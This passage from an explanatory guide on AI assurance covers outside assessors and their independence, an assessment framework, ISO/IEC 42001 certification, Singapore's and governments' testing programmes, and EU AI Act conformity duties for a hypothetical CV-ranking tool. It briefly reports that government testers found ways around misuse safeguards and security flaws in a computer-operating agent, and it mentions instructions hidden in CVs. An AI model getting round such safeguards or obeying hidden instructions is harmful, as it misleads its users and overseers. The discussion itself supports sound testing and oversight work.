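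Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the examples involving children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called those examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company should never have allowed such conversations. He acknowledged that it had enforced its ban on them inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had raised, and it declined to share the new version. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta later added rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots.

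Stone's statements don't explain how several departments approved rules that contradicted the company's own policies. Reviewers may have missed the passages in such a long document, or read them and not objected. A company can make missed passages less likely by having each reviewer sign for specific parts. For the ranking tool, the employment lawyer would have to read and sign the limit on the shortlisting gap and the retest result.

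## Bringing in an outside assessor

OpenAI's flattering update and Meta's chatbot rules both passed the companies' internal reviews. An outside assessor might have objected, because they would have had no launch date to meet and wouldn't have spent months getting used to the product. But companies usually choose and pay their assessors and decide what they can see, which can undo much of the benefit.

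### What an outsider adds

Outside assessors can check whether a developer's safety conclusions still hold when tested with methods different from its own. They can also supply expertise or extra staff, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for companies that build the most capable models.

Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool wants to confirm that retraining closed the gap between men and women. An assessor could have experienced recruiters rate a few hundred applications without seeing the tool's scores, then check whether the tool ranks women lower than the recruiters do. If nobody at the vendor understands how dyslexia affects written applications, the vendor might also hire an expert to help design a test. That expert could be useful even with close personal ties to the founder. Independence matters much more for the check on the gap, because employers and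 applicants would rely on the result.

The most independent assessors are rarely the best informed. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a US digital rights group, notes that insiders' direct access lets a company examine itself thoroughly. Outside assessors have less to gain from a good result, but the company must first give them access.

### What the assessor needs

An assessor who gets only a sales demonstration probably won't discover that the tool drops the right-hand column of some CVs. To find that out, they need the version on sale, the extracted text, the record of every test run and some time with the engineers.

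According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, people who look for security holes in ordinary software have established disclosure rules and some legal protection, but researchers who test AI products for safety without an invitation have nothing comparable. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for such protection.

The assessor also has to be competent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical testers understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter entry requirements, but the point seems right. Assessing the ranking tool also requires someone who knows recruitment well enough to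 suspect that a score favouring careers without gaps will hurt mothers.

Many assessors are small and can easily come to depend financially on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. An assessor with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left, so it may feel pressure to please them even if none threatens to leave. Desai adds that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the safeguards it is judging.

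The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI models, has published independence rules called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the rules miss evaluators who recently worked for the developer or have a job offer from it. The rules also can't deal with an evaluator who goes easy on one model in the hope of getting access to the next. An evaluator could therefore soften a report without breaking the rules, though these gaps don't show that any evaluator has done so.

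One remedy is to stop companies from choosing their assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding. It argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. Governments also test some models, so "entirely" is too strong, but the description fits the ranking tool reasonably well.

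The contract should let the assessor publish its conclusions, or at least disclose what it examined and whether it finished. Otherwise the vendor could hire three assessors and show customers only the most favorable report.

The published report also has to make clear who did the testing. In its *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), BABL AI says it audited the "bias testing assertions and related documentary evidence" of Harver, which has a platform for assessing soft skills. Harver made the claims about bias and BABL AI checked them. This is a respectable arrangement, but a customer who reads only the word "audit" may assume that BABL AI ran all the tests itself.

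### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have written one of the more complete procedures for an outside assessor. The assessor starts by identifying a person for each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of the affected community. For the ranking tool, these might be the founder, the product manager, an engineer, the employee who installs the tool for customers, a recruiter and an applicant. A "deployer" here pilots the system and fits it into existing work; the EU AI Act defines the term differently. In a small firm, one person may fill several roles.

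The assessor then interviews these people about each stage of the system's life, from deciding what problem it should solve to monitoring it in use. A chart of who is responsible for what at each stage helps the assessor decide what to question each person about most closely. The engineer should be able to explain where the training data came from, and the recruiter can describe what happens when 400 applications arrive on a Friday. The assessor also collects the data, source code, models and documentation, because people misremember things and sometimes describe their own work too favourably.

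The next step is a *maturity matrix*, a grid that describes poor and good practice on each topic. Each topic gets one grade for process and another for outcome, on a scale of Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading. One topic is whether the system fits the way the organisation works. The process is Lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome is Lagging if the old way was better in every relevant respect. Separate grades are useful because a team can study recruiters' work carefully and still build something that makes it worse.

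The matrix weights all topics equally so that it can suit any kind of system. This is convenient, but it is debatable for a hiring tool, where unfair rankings matter far more than a poor fit with office routines.

The assessor finally gives the whole system one of four grades:

1. The assessor did not get enough access to judge.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations in the industry.
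3. The system meets the baseline, but there is not enough evidence that it follows best practice.
4. The system meets best practice and the most advanced industry standards.

The report also recommends improvements, mostly taken from the matrix's description of the next level up. At the next visit, the assessor checks whether the organisation made them and, if not, finds out why. Kim and colleagues used earlier research and their own experience of building such systems to set the baseline, so a grade of 3 means that a product meets their idea of normal practice.

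### Two trials and six interviews

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already withdrawn it. The other was still in testing and was meant to improve how a public agency allocates housing assistance. The researchers interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, for one to two hours each.

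At the private firm, they found that leaders had pushed for the tagging tool "to show that they're doing something in the AI domain", though there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. The team had not properly consulted the tool's intended users. The designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", and users received it badly in testing.

At the housing agency, one of the intended users wanted specifics about what the system would do for people later in the process, but had no way to get them. Three successive teams had worked on the model. Staff on the tagging tool had also changed, so some interviewees couldn't explain decisions made before they arrived.

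These are real problems, and testing only for accuracy would probably have missed most of them. But Kim and colleagues report no repairs to either system. The tagging tool was no longer in use, and they don't describe any changes the housing agency made in response. They argue that an early assessment would have made the tagging tool's failure cheaper. That is plausible, though it is easier to see where a project went wrong once everyone knows it failed.

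The trials also tested only part of the method. The researchers relied on what people told them and did not collect data, performance figures or documentation from either organisation. A paying client assessed on the same basis might have to receive the first grade. The researchers interviewed no members of the affected communities, and one housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. The interviews about the tagging tool also helped shape the matrix, so it's not surprising that applying it revealed problems with that tool.

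The researchers interviewed six outside experts: three with experience at large financial companies, two lawyers from the car industry and the director of a non-profit. After watching a ten-minute presentation, the experts gave mostly favourable opinions. They found the framework comprehensive and thought trained assessors could learn it easily. But one found it too general, another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well, and some warned that two assessors might grade the same system differently.

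One of the lawyers said they could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to an outside assessment. Internal teams already know the business and the system, and an outside assessment takes time and money. Kim and colleagues accept that companies currently have little incentive to undergo one.

Kim and colleagues rightly call their evidence exploratory. To show that the framework works, researchers would have to assign some teams to use it and others to carry on as before, then follow both groups for long enough to see whose systems improved. They describe such a study but leave it for later. Part of their funding came from a research centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

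### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A company that wants something to show customers is more likely to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers its system for managing AI risks. ISO writes the standard, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates. Their auditors read the company's policies, interview staff and check a sample of records. The certificate means that the management system met the standard's requirements at the time of the audit. It usually lasts three years, with a smaller check each year.

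The auditors may never look at the ranking tool. If a company has 40 AI products and the auditors pick five at random, the tool has a one in eight chance of being picked. If they pick it, they check that the company followed its procedure, for example that it carried out the assessment and the right person signed it. It isn't their job to decide whether a two-point limit on the shortlisting gap was strict enough.

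An employer should read the scope on the certificate, which may cover only one office or line of business and leave out the team that trains the scoring model. The employer should also find out whether an accreditation body has approved the certifier, because otherwise nobody may have checked the auditors' competence.

A company can also use 42001 as the starting point for testing a product, which is different from getting certified. The testing firm Fairly AI did this in Singapore with a company whose tools screen job candidates. Fairly AI lists the risks, applies safeguards and then tests to measure the risk that remains, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2025). An employer would learn more about a hiring tool from these test results than from a certificate.

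### Singapore's testing programme

Fairly AI's work was part of a programme that the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by a Singapore government agency, launched in February 2025. The programme matched 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms from Singapore and eight other places. Under the rules in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be live or intended to go live. The tester had to come from an organisation that had neither built nor deployed the application, and had to run technical tests on the whole application instead of reviewing paperwork.

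Even deciding what to test took the participants considerable effort. Most organisations were interested in accuracy and robustness, the regulations for their particular use, and harmful content. Fairness was not on that list, perhaps partly because 12 of the 17 applications were for internal users, but it would be close to the top for the ranking tool.

Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in public-facing applications. They mostly needed test data for the particular use, which nobody already had, so people and AI had to create it. To judge the results, testers relied mainly on human reviewers and other language models. The AI Verify Foundation considers language models necessary for this because people can't check everything, but recommends calibrating them against human judgements. It also recommends testing the steps inside an application as well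 as its final output.

By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Two of the latest 13 pairs of testing firm and application were in recruitment. AIDX tested a feature on the job site Jobstreet that tells jobseekers how well they fit a vacancy, and Asenion tested Savos, an AI hiring agent made by impress.ai.

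The Savos tests covered CV scoring, bias and deliberate attacks, according to impress.ai's own account, *Savos featured in AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance Case Studies* (2026). The company says that business customers increasingly expect this kind of scrutiny before they use AI in hiring.

The programme is good evidence that outside testing of finished products is practical, but weaker evidence that such testing makes products safer. The pilot mainly aimed to work out how to test, and its summary of findings does not include the number of faults found or repaired. The companies also volunteered, and one that suspected its product discriminated would have had good reason not to take part.

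In May 2026, Singapore's digital minister announced an accreditation programme for outside AI testers, which is meant to settle who counts as competent. Firms that had already tested applications in the programme, including Asenion and AIDX, have expressed interest, and so has PwC.

### Government testers

Governments test some of the most capable models themselves, with the developers' permission. In November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes tested one model together, mainly to learn how to run joint tests (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024).

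In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with US and UK government testers, who had access to some systems before release. The testers found ways around safeguards against misuse, and security flaws in an OpenAI agent that operates a computer for its user. The companies reported that they fixed flaws and strengthened their safeguards. Both companies had their own expert testers, so this is decent evidence that outsiders find things insiders miss. But the developers wrote these accounts and chose what to include. The accounts are also about attacks and dangerous misuse, so they are little evidence of whether government testers would catch an unfair ranking.

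The US government has since set up a broader voluntary scheme. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a 30-day window in which developers could give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

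On 3 August, a White House official said the administration had finished the details of the tests, which measure how well models can hack. The official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed a start date either. The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the metrics, outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests are, and customers won't know what it means when a developer says it took part.

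At the end of September, the White House also got six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to sign a voluntary accord. Each company promised to have an "independent external auditor" assess its internal controls and to set up a board committee to examine the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Desai points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The audits could therefore differ greatly between companies even if all of them keep their promises.

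### The argument over third-party assessment

Outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in people with other expertise and other ways of looking for problems, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). But the organisation warns that good tests are hard to build, that assessors struggle to predict how people will use a system, and that experts don't agree on which risks matter most.

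The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes how a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people.

Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools and that prompted BABL AI's audit. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The required audits compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by disability or age. The ranking tool could mark down every dyslexic applicant and still pass such an audit, which the vendor could then use in its marketing.

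Supporters of outside assessment disagree about how much of it should be compulsory. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would check AI systems against set standards. Fathom prefers standards that set a required level of safety, which most current frameworks lack, to standards that set only how to measure it. It wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as major cyberattacks and loss of control. For harm to people and property, it prefers a voluntary system in which companies take part to gain customers, legal clarity and access to insurance.

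Assessment of the ranking tool would be voluntary, and those incentives may be weak for voluntary assessments. Few rejected applicants will know enough to sue, so an insurer has few claims to worry about. If "legal clarity" means that a verified company becomes harder to sue, it could also come close to what the Center for Democracy and Technology fears. An applicant whom the tool wrongly ranked 150th would then be worse off than if nobody had assessed the tool.

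The strongest pressure on vendors would probably have to come from employers. The outside report they ask for should name the version tested, the groups compared and anything the assessor was not allowed to see. A large employer could also insist on choosing the assessor and having the vendor pay.

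## What the EU AI Act's mandatory conformity assessment requires

From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act will require the ranking tool's vendor to complete a conformity assessment before it puts such a tool on the EU market, which includes Ireland. The vendor can do the whole assessment itself, as can most providers of high-risk systems outside regulated products. EU law therefore won't require an outside report, though an employer can insist on one.

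A provider must determine, in order, whether the Act bans the practice, whether the system is high-risk, whether an exception applies, and who carries out the assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the Act and changed the answers to some of these questions.

### Is the practice banned?

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, collecting photos indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases, and recognising emotions in workplaces and schools. Ranking job applications isn't among them. If the vendor added a feature that judged applicants' enthusiasm from their faces in video interviews, selling it would probably be illegal however thoroughly it was tested.

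The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and addresses the kind of harm that people caused with Grok. It covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider may not sell a system intended to make such material. It also may not sell a system that lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters on requests and images, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. A person or company that uses an image generator breaks the ban only if they use it to make such material.

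In practice, anyone selling an image generator in the EU now has to consider foreseeable misuse, whether or not they call this a risk assessment. But the ban on non-consensual images doesn't cover realistic images that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, even though these can also cause harm. Editing a photo of a woman to put her in a bikini, as many Grok users did, may well fall outside the ban, though other laws could apply.

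### Is the system high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on people would be a safety component, but software that only shortens waiting times would not, unless its failure could endanger someone.

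The 2026 amendments treat machinery, such as industrial robots, differently. The Commission must write matching AI requirements under the existing machinery law, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028.

Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The ranking tool falls under point 4(a), which covers recruitment and selection. The vendor can't avoid this by leaving the final decision to a recruiter because, as *EU AI Act* (Finn, 2026) explains, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. Splitting the tool into separate scoring and summary products wouldn't help either, because the Commission would judge linked systems as a whole if together they materially influence a decision about someone.

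Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, including how the provider advertises it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose assistant is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales page shows a recruiter sorting CVs with the assistant.

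An employer can also become a provider without meaning to. If it sets up an ordinary office chatbot to rank job applicants, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original maker must then help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that the chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system.

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. It extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*. Even the final text won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from it, so a vendor who disagrees with it should write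 down why.

### Does the exception apply?

Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
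- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about them, such as their likely performance at work. The ranking tool profiles candidates, so the exception doesn't cover it. The European Commission reaches the same result for an employment agency's system that ranks candidates for vacancies, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. A version of the tool that only converted CVs to a common layout would be much more likely to qualify.

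A provider who relies on the exception must document which condition applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile anyone, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). It must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission tried to drop this registration but failed, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The amendments did remove the short summary of the provider's reasons from the register. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but a rejected applicant who looks up the system will see only which condition the provider claims, not why it applies.

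### The ranking tool and a shopping chatbot

For contrast, suppose an online shop has a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and suggests shoes.

| Question | Ranking tool | Shopping chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Act ban it? | No | No, unless it harmfully manipulates or exploits customers |
| Is it high-risk under Annex I? | No | No |
| Is it high-risk under Annex III? | Yes, as a recruitment tool | No |
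| Does Article 6(3) exempt it? | No, because it profiles applicants | The question doesn't arise |
| Who assesses conformity? | The vendor | Nobody |
| What are the main duties? | All the high-risk requirements, from 2 December 2027 | Transparency, since 2 August 2026 |

The chatbot must make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Piñeiro (2026) says in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the transparency duties are meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with AI. The provider must also mark generated text in a form that other software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking.

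The shop's chatbot would become a high-risk system if it also assessed whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, which is another use listed in Annex III. It would then need a conformity assessment.

### What the vendor has to show

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for a high-risk system, and Article 17 sets requirements for the company that provides it.

| Article | What the provider must do | An example for the ranking tool |
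|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find, estimate and reduce risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, throughout the system's life | Keep bulk rejection on the list of harms and review it after each update |
| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias | Check how past hiring decisions treated career breaks |
| 11, technical documentation | Describe, before sale, how the system works and how it meets the requirements | Keep a file of designs, data sources and test results |
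| 12, record-keeping | Build in automatic logs | Log which version produced each ranking |
| 13, information for deployers | Supply clear instructions that cover limits and known risks | Tell employers that tests covered only English applications for office jobs |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system, and help them avoid trusting it too much | Let recruiters reorder the list, and show them some low-ranked applications |
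| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach appropriate levels, declare the accuracy, and protect against errors and attacks | Resist instructions hidden in CVs |
| 17, quality management | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring and responsibility | Name the person who approves each release |

Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and thresholds it has defined beforehand, and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. But like the voluntary frameworks, the Act sets no acceptable gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates, so an authority that found a vendor's limit too generous would have to argue that the limit was inappropriate for this tool.

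The amendments make it easier for the vendor to legally test how the tool treats applicants with disabilities, which is one of its harder tests. This can require health data, which EU data protection law restricts. Under the new Article 4a, providers may use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or no longer need it. Employers who use the tool have a similar permission but no duty to use it. The vendor can use Article 4a before December 2027.

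A firm with 15 employees can also use a simplified form for the technical documentation once the Commission has produced one, and can simplify parts of its quality management if it has no partner or linked companies. Its product still has to meet the same requirements. The supplier of its language model must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the firm needs, which could help a great deal because a small customer otherwise has little leverage over a large AI company.

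### Who carries out the assessment

The ranking tool's vendor uses *internal control*, which doesn't require any outsider to read the technical documentation before the first sale. Annex VI sets out three steps. The vendor verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plan for the tool match that documentation.

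Providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight high-risk areas listed in Annex III. The exception is biometrics, which includes systems that identify people by their faces at a distance. Providers of these systems may need a *notified body*, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess conformity. Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can inspect the training data, require more tests or run its own, and get access to the model itself if the other checks are not enough. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate and then carries out periodic audits.

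Even a biometrics provider can choose internal control if it fully applies harmonised standards or similar EU specifications that cover the requirements. This option is not yet realistic because most of the standards were still in development in October 2026, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

For AI in a product covered by Section A of Annex I, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the existing product law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. For example, a notified body for medical devices would normally assess AI software for diagnosing illness and examine the AI as part of that assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, manufacturers keep that option only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

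When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it justified relying on self-assessment by arguing that professional certifiers knew product safety, while most Annex III systems posed a different kind of risk. An inspector who understands lifts may not know how to test a hiring tool for discrimination, and a certificate from that inspector could give false reassurance. The Commission can later extend the notified-body route to the other seven Annex III areas.

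Large AI companies have a different supervisor, but their assessment is no stricter. If Google built a ranking tool on its own model, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, would supervise the tool. Google would still carry out its own conformity assessment.

### From the declaration to the next assessment

After the assessment, the vendor signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the claim that the tool complies, and keeps it for ten years. It also adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking, so an employer can tell from a missing number that none was involved. The vendor must also register itself and the tool in the EU database.

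The vendor then has to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing information about how the tool performs in use. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. The vendor must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the vendor would probably have to report unlawful discrimination against disabled applicants if it learned that the tool had caused it. A public equality body can obtain the vendor's documents through the supervising authority.

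A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the tool was originally meant for office jobs, selling it to hospitals to hire nurses would count. Replacing the language model is harder to classify. A vendor that expects to update the model every few months should use its original file to describe those updates and the tests that will follow each one.

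### Penalties

Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover (Mills, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, 2026). The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaching the high-risk requirements, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. The higher figure normally applies, but the lower one is the limit for small and medium-sized firms. For high-risk and misleading-information fines, the amendments extend the lower limit to somewhat larger companies, which have fewer than 750 employees according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

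For a firm with 15 employees and a turnover of €2 million, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk requirements would be €60,000. Mills reports a Commission estimate that compliance costs between €23,850 and €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Authorities can also order a vendor to withdraw its tool from the market, which for a company with only one product would be much worse than the fine. A vendor that compared only the fine with the cost of compliance would therefore underestimate the risk of not complying.

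### Dates and older systems

The high-risk requirements apply to systems on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027. They apply to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The European Union postponed both dates mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Systems already on the market are exempt from the high-risk requirements until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the provider first sold that type and model. If the vendor lawfully sells its first copy of the ranking tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without a conformity assessment, whereas a vendor whose first sale is two days later must do the assessment before selling.

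Few AI products stay the same for long, so many vendors will lose this exemption through ordinary updates. But the exemption also gives them a reason to delay improvements. Retraining the scoring model to stop it penalising career breaks, for example, might trigger the full requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. The bans have no exemption for older systems.

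### What stays voluntary

Most AI products are neither banned nor high-risk, and the Act requires little of their providers beyond transparency and efforts to train staff. The shopping chatbot's provider doesn't have to list possible harms, test for them or set criteria for release. Article 95 asks the AI Office and EU states to encourage *codes of conduct*, under which companies voluntarily apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to such products. A code can also set measurable objectives for matters such as energy use, accessibility and the diversity of development teams. Companies can write these codes themselves or with others. A company doesn't earn a CE marking by signing a code, and it doesn't breach the Act merely by breaking one.

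The Commission also runs the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for companies that want to meet key obligations of the Act before the deadlines. Even after the deadlines, a vendor of a high-risk tool can do more than the law requires, for example by hiring an outside assessor or publishing its test results.

### The deployer's own assessment

Under Article 27, some deployers will have to carry out a separate *fundamental rights impact assessment* of a high-risk system. The duty mainly covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital would have to do one before using the ranking tool, while a private accountancy firm normally would not.

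The vendor's conformity assessment covers the tool in general, while the hospital would describe its own use: how often it will rank applicants with the tool, whom this could affect and how, who will oversee the tool, and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong. The hospital may know that one recruiter handles 400 applications in an afternoon, which the vendor can only guess. The hospital can reuse relevant parts of an assessment it has done under data protection law.

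The hospital must notify the supervising authority of the results, but it doesn't need approval to go ahead. The duty starts on 2 December 2027. In November 2026, the European Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use, open for comment until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

The accountancy firm does not have to carry out this assessment, but it still has duties as a deployer. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system to help decide about them. An applicant ranked 150th would then at least know that the tool had produced a ranking and could complain about it.

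## Reusing a voluntary assessment for EU conformity

The vendor of the ranking tool may already have a list of harms, trial results, a limit on the shortlisting gap and a signed release record when it starts its conformity assessment. It can reuse much of this, but the Act also requires things that voluntary frameworks leave out. The vendor also has to follow a European standard that has been through a particular legal process if it wants a presumption of conformity.

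### How a standard gains legal effect

The process starts with a request from the European Commission. For the AI Act, the Commission sent a request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act, and amended the request in 2025. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.

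Experts appointed by national standards bodies write the drafts in a joint committee. Commission officials attend the meetings and explain the law, but they don't write the text or vote on it. A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone can comment, and the national bodies vote on the final version. CEN-CENELEC then publishes the standard. Companies can follow it from that day, but it has no legal effect yet.

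Next, the European Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request. It described the checklist it uses in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For example, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the draft AI standards and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

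If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. It can cite a standard with restrictions, as it did with three standards for radio equipment (European Commission, 2025). National governments and the European Parliament can object after the citation, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. If an Irish authority doubted that the ranking tool complied, the authority would have to prove that the tool didn't. A vendor who had used their own method would have to defend it "line by line" (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). Using a standard is still voluntary, even though the assessment is mandatory.

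The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements that a standard addresses, according to the European Commission's *OJEU citation EC checklist*. A vendor that followed a quality management standard couldn't use it to show that its training data were representative.

Private organisations therefore write texts with legal effects, which is why the European Ombudsman became involved. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that a few large companies dominated the drafting and that the public could not see who the experts worked for. The Commission replied that, according to a survey of the committee, more than half of the experts were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because an independent expert could be a consultant with corporate clients. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission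 ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) closed the case on 25 November with no finding of maladministration. The Ombudsman considered the Commission's review of the standards meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press for more openness.

### Where the standards stand

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the standards to be finished. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026).

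CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard mainly to Article 17, which covers the provider's quality management system. But in its 2025 request for standards, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15. A vendor who wants to rely on EN 18286 should therefore check which articles the decision names and whether it contains restrictions, and read the annex that matches the standard's clauses to the Act.

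The risk management standard matters more for applicants, but it is further from completion. CEN-CENELEC sent the draft, prEN 18228, to public enquiry in May 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. EN 18286 took about four months from the close of its formal vote to citation. At that pace, the vote on prEN 18228 would have to close by the end of July 2027 for the Commission to cite the standard before the high-risk requirements apply on 2 December. The process could take longer because acceptable risk is more contentious than quality management.

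If the standards come too late or are inadequate, the Commission can write its own *common specifications*, which also give a presumption of conformity. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if a finished standard proved inadequate.

In the meantime, the vendor can use prEN 18228 as a guide, though CEN-CENELEC warns on the cover that the draft may change without notice.

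### Risk to objectives and risk to people

Many companies already manage risk according to ISO 31000, a guide for organisations of any kind. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad. If the vendor aims to sign 50 customers this year, an unreliable supplier is a risk, and so is the chance that a competitor fails and its customers look for a replacement.

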